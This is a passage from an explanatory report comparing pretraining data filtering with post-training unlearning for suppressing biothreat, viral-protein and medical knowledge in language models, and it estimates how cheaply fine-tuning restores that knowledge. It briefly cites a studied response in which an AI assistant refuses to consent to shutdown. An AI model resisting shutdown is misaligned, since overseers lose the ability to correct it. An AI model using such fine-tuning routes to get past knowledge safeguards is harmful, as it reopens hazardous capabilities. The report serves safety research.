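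Small pieces of a document can also affect a model's output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model's output, on models with up to 52 billion parameters, and traced some effects to a single phrase or sentence in a longer text. A filter that classifies the whole text by its main subject could easily keep that sentence.

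Grosse and colleagues also found that a few texts had much more influence on an answer than the rest, but that the total influence was still spread over many texts. A missed document is therefore unlikely by itself to give a model a typical ability. However, they could search only a fraction of the training data, and influence functions can be a poor guide to what would happen if someone retrained the model without a given text.

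### Text that helps without being about the subject

Text can make a model better at a subject without being about it, and a topic filter will keep such text. Suppose a developer wanted a model not to know how to build a sundial and deleted every document about sundials. The remaining data would still include astronomy books that describe the sun's path across the sky, geometry books that explain angles, and gardening guides that describe where shadows fall at different times of day. A model that had learned all of this might be able to design a sundial, and a classifier trained to recognise text about sundials would not have flagged any of it.

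Filtering by topic still seems to work well for medicine, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored poorly on exams. But Rathi and Radford warn that some influential tokens could get through unnoticed because their effect is harder to trace.

Grosse and colleagues found an example of text that influences an answer without sharing its subject. They examined a response in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts included a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert, which a filter for discussions of AI shutdown would not have removed.

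This indirect influence seems to matter more for methods than for facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, then ranked five million pieces of training text by their estimated influence on the answers.

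The 500 most influential texts contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematics problems, the influential texts almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. They instead showed how to solve that kind of problem, often with a formula or code. A text that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same type.

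A topic filter should therefore work better against facts than against methods. A model would probably be unable to state the height of Mount Everest if every text that gives it were deleted, but it could still work out a sum without having seen the answer. The evidence comes from arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Ruis and colleagues didn't pretrain models without the influential texts. Scientific work usually needs both specific facts and general methods, so a filter that removes only the facts could still prevent some tasks.

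The same limit appears in theory. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) considers a perfect filter that removes every harmful example. If the safe data are independent of the removed examples, the trained weights contain no information about those particular examples. But the safe data can still help the model do the harmful task, so the filter doesn't guarantee that the model can't do it.

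Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia to measure how much biology a model learns from articles on neighbouring subjects. One filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier placed under biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A broader filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Loss on biology was higher with the broader filter, so the model had been learning some biology from the neighbouring articles.

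Both filters made the model worse on neighbouring subjects. The broader filter did much more damage, as expected, since it had deleted the articles on those subjects. The narrow filter had kept all those articles, but it still raised the model's loss on them above the unfiltered model's. Biology articles evidently help a model predict text about medicine and chemistry. Both filters slightly improved the model on culture, geography and history, because it spent more of its training on those subjects.

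This experiment can't separate the effect of adjacent knowledge from the effect of missed text. Shilov and colleagues gave each article a single topic, so an article labelled as medicine could contain several paragraphs of plain biology. Some of the broader filter's benefit must have come from removing those paragraphs, which a token filter might have removed without deleting the whole article.

### False biology that raised test scores

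O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the papers that represent the forget domain. One version contained errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers added these documents to the last phase of training, expecting them to lower the models' scores on the biothreat proxy.

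The false documents often raised the scores of filtered models instead. They seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the subject in later fine-tuning, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding the documents worked better than filtering alone. This surprised the researchers, because Anthropic had earlier reported success in changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

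They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test. A model trained on many biology papers may be better at picking the answer that sounds like biology writing, even if the papers were all false. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the models consistent false beliefs, since one rewritten paper could contradict another.

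Some of the rewritten papers may also have kept true background information. O'Brien and colleagues say that properly made false text shouldn't teach correct facts, but they don't report checking every statement in their documents. If true statements remained, part of the rise in scores could reflect real knowledge.

Harmless biology text could raise proxy scores as the false documents did, so a higher score after training on a neighbouring subject wouldn't prove that the model had learned anything hazardous.

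### Inferring what no document states

A model might also work out a missing fact from hints spread over many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no training example included that fact, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers repeated the test with four other cities.

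When asked to name the places, the fine-tuned models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the food eaten there. The models had to combine the hints without writing out any reasoning.

In another test, models trained on individual coin flips had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. In a third test, models trained on input-output pairs could often write the mathematical function that connected them.

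The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This suggests the models combined the hints during training rather than when they answered. Such knowledge would be difficult to filter because each hint looks harmless alone and the conclusion appears nowhere in the data.

The parallel with a filtered corpus is limited because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris, including its location, country and food. Fine-tuning taught it only that an unfamiliar label referred to a familiar place. A model trained without text about a subject would have no such knowledge to connect the hints to, so it would have to infer the missing facts. The function test is closer to this case, but the functions were simple, such as adding 14, and the models struggled with more complicated ones.

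The hints were also unusually easy to use. The models trained on more than 5,000 examples for each city, all in a similar format with no irrelevant text between them. Pretraining data contains far more distractions, although its variety might also help models use the hints. The researchers considered the ability unreliable. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning.

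*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw inferences about data they see later. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to answer questions that combine two known facts, such as who taught a person's father, without writing out the intermediate step, but only with a lot of training data. Grosse and colleagues found that a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer.

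### Whether larger models will fill the gaps

Several of these findings suggest that larger models will be better at reconstructing what a filter removes. *Connecting the Dots* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models drew on more abstractly related text. Neither result came from a filtered model, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in more than size.

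The direct evidence on filtering suggests the opposite, since Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective as models grew. But Rathi and Radford measured effectiveness by compute slowdown, which compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, so it can grow even while the filtered models slowly improve at medicine. For safety, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than that comparison.

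No published experiment has used filtered language models close in size to the leading ones, so no one has tested Rathi and Radford's warning that the trend could reverse. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and much less training than leading models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* examines the effect of scale only in protein models.

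Leading models can also fill gaps by reasoning at length in writing before they answer, which the experiments on hidden inference deliberately excluded. Rathi and Radford see one advantage in this, because a model that has to work out a missing subject step by step will write much more about it than one that remembers the answer, giving a monitoring system more chances to detect it. This only helps if the company runs the model on its own servers rather than releasing the weights.

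## Recovering the missing knowledge by fine-tuning

A filtered model can still learn the missing subject if someone fine-tunes it on enough of the kind of text the filter removed. Most researchers consider the knowledge recovered once the model does as well on that subject as an unfiltered model of the same size.

### Ten thousand steps on proxy text

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on biothreat proxy text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards lasted.

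A model that resists fine-tuning may still be learning slowly. O'Brien and colleagues present their results as curves and don't give a figure for how much of the lost knowledge had returned by the last step. They claim only that resistance lasted up to 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which implies that the filtered models had recovered it by the end. Neither reading provides evidence that the models would have resisted for much longer.

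A determined attacker might also do better than the curves suggest, because they show the average of four fine-tuning runs and an attacker needs only the best one. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks to be as strong as they could make them, but they point out that such tests can give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

The test was long compared with earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to restore dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest run was 3,000 steps, and four of the studies stopped at 20 steps or fewer. Some safeguards failed well before the run ended, so these step counts measure how hard researchers tried, not how long each safeguard lasted.

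When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores on the biothreat proxy did not change, whereas a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. This resistance to harmless fine-tuning is probably the clearest practical advantage of filtering. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents won't restore the missing subject by accident, unless those documents cover it.

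The researchers also tampered with the models' internal activations without changing the weights. This was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that the tampering taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning could do the same, which would make the models seem to have recovered more knowledge than they had.

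### What the run costs

The protein paper comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research organisation), the University of Oxford and several other institutions. In a footnote, the team estimates that fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-parameter model for ten thousand steps would cost about $50, and in any case less than $100.

The estimate starts from the 17 hours on two graphics processors that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The AISI-led team takes this as the total for all four runs, which makes 34 processor-hours, and allows close to 10 for a single run of the more demanding kind. At $5 an hour, that comes to $50. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token gives a similar answer. The run needs

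6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

and a processor working at the speed the team assumes elsewhere in its paper would take about ten hours to do them.

Training one of these models took about 15,600 processor-hours, more than a thousand times as much computation as the attacker's fine-tuning run. Building the full two-stage filter and running it on the corpus took about 20 times as much computation as that run.

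If the models had not fully caught up after 10,000 steps, the $50 covered only a partial recovery. That hardly changes the conclusion, because doubling the run would cost only another $50.

O'Brien and colleagues conceded most of this in the original paper. They call 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and note that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more. They hope instead that attackers will struggle to get good data. Because building WMDP cost more than $200,000, they infer that a high-quality dataset could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. The AISI-led team partly accepts this point in a footnote, which says that its estimate assumes a suitable dataset is already available and that some people may lack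 the skill to fine-tune a language model at all.

The $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, however. It paid for exam questions as well as the papers, and someone who only wants to fine-tune a model doesn't need the questions. But the WMDP papers are a fairly harmless proxy, and collecting truly hazardous text would take someone who can recognise it. Someone with that much expertise would need the model's help less. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into such a dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it is not well understood, and they leave it to future work.

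### Withholding viral proteins

In some fields, the filtered data are already public. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. During training, it learns to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release the weights, and some have filtered the training data to make release safer. The DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

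Nobody had measured how durable this kind of filter is before the AISI-led study, which AISI published on 26 October 2026. Other researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the withheld genomes and improved its predictions, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost performance they had recovered.

The AISI-led team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. For each size, it trained one model on all the proteins and others on filtered sets. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and anything closely resembling one, which made up 4.8% of the sequences, while the narrowest removed 0.11%. The viral proteins were the forget domain and everything else was the retain domain.

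Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins in every model, and by more in larger ones, but changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size. The table shows the effect of the broadest filter and the fine-tuning needed to undo it for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The last two columns give ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

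| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Fine-tuning tokens to recover | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | Under 0.13 billion | Under $1 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | Under 0.13 billion | Under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | $47 to $79 |

The gap widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Predictions about mutations show this most clearly. The team compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it rose by almost exactly the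 same amount for both. Filtering had no clear effect on this task below 650 million parameters, so testing only small models would not have revealed the difference.

Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size and cost less than $80 in computing even at 3 billion parameters. Restoring predictions about mutations cost even less. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones. The team concludes that filtering is moderately effective at suppressing a capability but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

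These results come from one training run per model and one family of models. The team stopped training earlier than the original developers of ESM-2 had, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing, so longer training would probably have made the filter look stronger. But the team tried only one kind of attack, and there may be others that take fewer resources. They didn't measure whether any of the models could help someone cause harm.

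### Why the studies disagree about size

The two studies that examined how recovery varies with model size seem to contradict each other. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until each one matched the medical loss of its unfiltered counterpart, and larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to do so. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share, and the team notes the conflict.

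Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams chose the amount of pretraining text. Pretraining and fine-tuning take about the same computation per token for a given model, so

share of pretraining = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens.

The AISI-led team trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so any increase in fine-tuning tokens raised their share relative to that fixed total. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so their largest model, with about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, had about 30 times as much text. If the largest model had needed ten times as many fine-tuning tokens, its share would still have fallen to about a third of the smallest model's. With a fixed budget like the one in the protein study, the share would have risen tenfold.

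Glarou and Jaggi, who also trained larger models on more text, published the token counts for their medical models. After document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, and one with about a billion parameters needed 100,000. As a share of pretraining tokens, the amount needed fell about twelvefold, almost entirely because the larger model had nine times as much pretraining text. With token removal, the larger model needed more fine-tuning tokens than the smaller one (230,000 versus 160,000), but the share still fell about sixfold.

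The training budget can't explain the whole difference, because the number of fine-tuning tokens needed also changed differently with model size. It rose at least sevenfold between the 35-million and 650-million-parameter protein models, but fell slightly in the medical models with document filtering. The AISI-led team had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. They found that larger models did learn more from each step, but that filtering had also left them further behind, which outweighed their faster learning.

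That explanation fits the medical results fairly well. Document filtering raised the loss on medical exam answers by about the same amount at every model size, between 1.2 and 1.4, and the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery didn't grow with size. Token removal did more damage to larger models, which also needed more fine-tuning tokens to recover. The fit is only rough, because Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery on articles rather than exam answers and used a somewhat stronger token filter for the largest model.

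It is also less certain that the share in the protein study keeps rising for the largest models. The 650-million-parameter model needed between 0.29% and 0.33% of its pretraining tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model between 0.25% and 0.42%. These ranges overlap, so the share may have stopped growing. The dollar cost clearly rose, because each token takes more computation in a larger model.

An attacker cares about the dollar cost of restoring the knowledge, while its share of pretraining matters only to someone comparing safeguards. The AISI-led team suggests that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a 300-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter some people but is tiny compared with the cost of training such a model. This estimate is also a guess, since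 it extrapolates to a model a hundred times larger than the largest in the study.

### How small is small?

The table compares the published amounts. The first row gives the length of the whole run because O'Brien and colleagues don't report a point of recovery. The costs of the medical runs are estimates based on the AISI-led team's price of $4 per processor-hour.

| Filtered model | Test | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost |
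|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, 6.9 billion parameters | Exam questions | 305 million | 0.06% | About $50 |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion parameters | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% | $47 to $79 |
| Medicine, document filter, 1 billion parameters | Loss on medical articles | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Under one cent |
| Medicine, token removal, 1 billion parameters | Loss on medical articles | 0.23 million | 0.001% | Under one cent |

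Steps are the least useful unit for comparing studies, because researchers choose how much data goes into each one. The largest protein model recovered in no more than 5,000 steps, half the length of the biothreat run, but those steps could include about four times as many tokens. Tokens aren't fully comparable either, because a protein model's tokens are amino acids rather than pieces of text.

The medical figures are so low that they probably measure something other than medical knowledge. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. But a model could pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing from it, which would lower its loss on other medical articles. A document filter also leaves many short medical passages in the corpus, so the model had less to relearn.

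Another result from Glarou and Jaggi supports this reading. They trained some models with both the document filter and active suppression of medicine during pretraining. At a billion parameters, a suppressed model needed 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, about 20 times as many as a model trained with the filter alone. When they continued fine-tuning to about eight times that amount, the suppressed model still trailed the filter-only model on medical exam answers, long after both had matched the unfiltered model on articles. Two models can therefore both match an unfiltered model's loss on articles and still differ in medical knowledge.

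The choice of test text can also change how filters compare. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal needed nearly nine times as many tokens to recover as one trained with document filtering, while one trained with loss masking needed about twice as many. Glarou and Jaggi found only a twofold advantage for token removal. Rathi and Radford's test counts only medical tokens, which may account for part of the difference. Their models were also larger, and the two teams used different classifiers.

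Almost anyone who would try this could afford the computing power in all of these cases, and O'Brien and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to filtering, don't claim otherwise. The difficulty depends mainly on the data. An attacker who already has suitable data would spend less than $100, but collecting the data and judging whether it is correct may take months of work, which the price of computing doesn't include.

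### Controlling the data

The AISI-led team concludes that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard and that it may be necessary to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. One of its results gives some support to controlling the data. When a filter removed only some families of viruses, a 650-million-parameter model became worse mostly on those families, and its performance on the others hardly changed. The models apparently needed data from a family to become good at predicting its proteins, and didn't work them out from related families. Restricting data on one family could therefore keep people from obtaining the capability for that family, but it would give little protection against misuse of another.

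In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the protein study, propose a system of this kind. They would sort pathogen data into five levels by how much it could add to a model's dangerous capabilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions, and controls would become stricter at each level above it. For the most sensitive data, they favour secure computing environments, where approved researchers run their code on the data and can take away only results that have been checked. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large models.

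They argue that these controls could make open models safer to release. If attackers can't get the data they need for fine-tuning, a developer has less reason to worry about publishing a filtered model's weights. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then does so much good.

The proposal sensibly covers only newly created data, since nobody can recall what is already on thousands of computers, but existing data would remain available. The AISI-led team left the cost of finding data out of its estimates because most of the relevant protein data are public. The proposal would also do little about the published papers and textbooks from which language models learn biology. For text, the barrier that O'Brien and colleagues describe is the expertise needed to select and check the material, and an access rule can do little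 to strengthen that barrier.

Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels assume a capability depends on data closely related to it. Some existing models make useful predictions from less specialised data than the system would restrict, and if future models generalise better, the levels would need revision. The protein study found a modest effect of this kind. Further training on data that the filter had allowed closed between a third and two-thirds of the largest filtered model's original gap on viral mutations, depending on the test. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

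O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study them, but did not release the text their filter had removed. The AISI-led team did not release its models, the withheld data or its fine-tuning code.

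## Filtering compared with unlearning after training

Fine-tuning can undo a pretraining filter for less than $100 in computing. The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, which suppresses hazardous knowledge after the model has learned it. Several teams have compared the two directly, and each found that restoring the knowledge took more fine-tuning in filtered models than in unlearned ones, from 1.5 times to more than ten times as much.

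### How RMU and circuit breaking change activations

Filters that use linear probes or SAE features use one model's internal activations to decide which text to remove before a new model is trained. RMU and circuit breaking, the unlearning methods in most of these comparisons, instead change the internal activations of a model that already knows the subject.

Li and colleagues introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, together with the WMDP benchmark. It pushes the activations on forget text towards a single random vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes this vector as c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets the length. A second part of the training keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. In a simple form, the loss is

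loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations at one layer of the model being trained and at the same layer of the original model, and α is the weight on the second term.

Suppose each token has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If one virology term originally produced (3, 1) and another produced (1, 4), RMU pushes both towards (6, 8). Later layers then receive almost the same numbers for both terms and can hardly distinguish them.

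O'Brien and colleagues describe circuit breaking as training that turns the activations on forget text to any direction at right angles to their original one, while preserving the activations on harmless text. Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results gives zero. For example, original activations of (3, 1) could become (−1, 3), because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The new activations then carry no information along the old direction for later layers to use. The researchers trained small add-on components called adapters to do this and left the original weights unchanged.

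They also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to avoid it despite the disturbance.

Neither method has to erase facts from the weights. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model by adjusting parts of only three layers, which raised its loss on medical text to 10.73, about three times the loss of a model trained with token removal. A model that gave each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in their vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 11.5, so the unlearned model did little better than random guessing. But its loss fell steeply within the first few steps of fine-tuning, far too soon for it to have relearned medicine, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

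### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model and compared the result with their filtered models. The table shows which approach led to lower scores on the biothreat proxy.

| Test | Lower biothreat proxy scores |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Cloze questions, with no visible options | Filtering, slightly |
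| 16 solved questions added to the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Text optimised by an algorithm to draw out answers | Filtering, on average |
| Tampering with activations, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
| Tampering with activations, cloze | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on biothreat proxy text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | Filtering |

Neither approach is clearly better on the first four tests, which leave the model unaltered, and both had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking does better on multiple-choice questions, possibly because a filtered model can still compare the options and guess without knowing the facts. Solved examples may help it do that. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of hazardous biology in general, which probably makes the options harder to use. Cloze questions leave less room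 for guessing, which favours filtering.

The last two tests matter most for open-weight models. Ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, so an attacker doesn't need any data on the dangerous subject. Obtaining that data is the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge in a filtered model.

The comparison covers only one family of unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found in earlier tests that it was the most tamper-resistant method available. They left out TAR, which was designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, because it takes a lot of computation and is hard to get working. In earlier studies, TAR had also resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and made models less fluent.

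### Filtering against RMU

Rathi and Radford used RMU to unlearn medicine from their unfiltered models, with medical articles as the forget text and Project Gutenberg books as the retain text. They then put the unlearned models through the same medical fine-tuning test as the filtered ones.

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test on their Wikipedia models, with biology as the forget domain. The unlearned model returned to the unfiltered model's biology loss after 13 million tokens of biology text. The model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and the one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million.

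| Study | Model size | Unlearning method | Filter | Fine-tuning needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Circuit breaking | Whole documents | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | RMU | Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | RMU | Loss masking | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | RMU | Token removal | 13 times |
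| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | RMU | Biology articles | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | RMU | Biology and related articles | 7 times |

### Why the advantage of document filtering varies

Document filtering looks far better than unlearning in O'Brien and colleagues' study but only slightly better in Rathi and Radford's. Neither paper explains the difference. The designs of the two studies suggest several possible reasons, but no experiment has tested them.

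One difference is how much of the subject each filter left in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered a narrow subject, and their filtered models scored at or near chance on the cloze questions. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine, a vast subject, and chose the threshold with the best F1. Their document filter therefore left medical passages in many of the documents it kept, so fine-tuning began with a model that had already learned some medicine. Token removal also filters those passages, and its 13-fold advantage is close to what O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering.

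The two studies also measured recovery differently. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. A model can lower that loss quickly by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style. If a filtered model can recover almost immediately by this measure, an unlearned one can't recover many times faster. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, where style helps less. Their figure of "more than an order of magnitude" compares a 10,000-step attack with earlier safeguards that failed within several hundred steps, so it isn't a ratio between two measured points of full recovery.

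Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that how quickly a filtered model appears to recover depends heavily on the measure. Before computing loss, they adjusted each model's overall token probabilities, so that a model wouldn't seem ignorant of biology just because it gave biology words a low probability everywhere. This removes some of the quick gains from vocabulary, and their filtered models needed tens of millions of tokens to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical test, which made no such adjustment, document-filtered models needed about 100,000 tokens. Other differences also contribute to this gap, including Shilov and colleagues' much larger batches, which use more tokens per step.

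Model size may also matter. As Rathi and Radford's models grew, the share of pretraining compute needed for recovery fell faster for RMU than for filtering. A larger advantage for filtering at 6.9 billion parameters would fit that trend, but size can't be the main explanation across all three studies because a 254-million-parameter model showed a 6.5-fold advantage.

The choice of unlearning method probably doesn't explain filtering's advantage either. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with the method that had done best in earlier tamper-resistance tests, which should have made the advantage smaller.

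The 1.5-fold figure is therefore a reason for caution about a document filter that leaves much of the subject in the data, especially if the measure is loss on typical text. It is weak evidence about a strict filter for a narrow subject. The tenfold figure is more relevant to such a filter, but it comes from a single set of models.

### Newer unlearning methods

Some researchers trying to make unlearning last start from the idea that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights at a point where a small change in almost any direction restores the knowledge. They use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to train the model so that the knowledge stays suppressed when the weights shift slightly. SAM can be added to negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to give a lower probability to text it should forget. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that this addition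 made NPO as robust as TAR.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports weaker results for SAM. In its tests, SAM sometimes slightly reduced how much knowledge returned, but not consistently, and often with a loss of general ability. The paper proposes a different addition, MCU, which targets minor components of a model's activations. Adding MCU to RMU lowered scores after fine-tuning, both on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and on a third dataset. The best results came from combining MCU with other unlearning techniques.

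*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports one of the larger improvements, from adding a method called BECON to NPO. The researchers unlearned WMDP-Bio knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, and then fine-tuned it on text from the forget set. They scored it by "unlearning effectiveness", which is 1 minus accuracy:

- After 60 samples, the model with NPO alone scored 0.37, which means it answered 63% of questions correctly.
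- After the same 60 samples, the model with NPO and BECON scored 0.64, or 36% correct.

The second result is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so BECON clearly helped in this test. But an attack with 60 samples is very small compared with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used, and a safeguard that withstands it could easily fail against theirs.

Two other papers explain why such tests can mislead. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio text. Some methods slowed relearning, but only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was small. None prevented relearning once the researchers tried a wide enough range of learning rates. A test at one badly chosen rate would have made some of the methods look robust.

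*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After a modest amount of fine-tuning, the version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. A model that is damaged badly enough will score poorly on every subject, even after fine-tuning, so a low score on a dangerous subject is weak evidence that unlearning worked unless the model still performs well on other tasks.

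These methods may well narrow the gap, but the tests mostly compare them with earlier unlearning methods. The tests also start from finished models such as Zephyr-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have no versions trained on filtered data. A fair comparison would need to train two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, apply the newer method to the unfiltered model, and then run the same long attack on both.

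### What each approach costs the developer

Unlearning takes very little computation. Rathi and Radford ran RMU for 1,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 8 million in total. Pretraining their largest model took roughly 36 billion tokens, assuming the usual 20 per parameter. Even if RMU takes several times as much computation per token, it adds well under 0.2% to the computation used in training.

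Filtering the data before a training run adds little computation (0.83% in O'Brien and colleagues' study), but a developer who already has an unfiltered model must train another one. At the $4 to $5 per processor-hour used in estimates of the attacker's costs, retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $60,000 to $80,000, and retraining a leading model would cost far more.

Timing also affects how easily a developer can correct mistakes. If tests on a finished model reveal an unexpected dangerous skill, the developer can apply unlearning straight away. If unlearning damages harmless biology knowledge, the developer can go back to the original weights and try different settings. A developer who discovers that a filter removed too much or too little has already paid for the training run.

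Unlearning is often the more practical choice for a model that stays on a company's servers, because users can't freely alter its weights. A company that plans to release the weights has a much stronger reason to pay for filtering.

### Combining the two

A developer can filter the data and then apply unlearning to the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, which made them resistant to prompts containing solved examples, where filtering alone had done worse. The models also became more resistant to tampering with their activations and less able to use hazardous biology text supplied in the prompt, a use that filtering can't prevent. The researchers say only that circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements" against fine-tuning.

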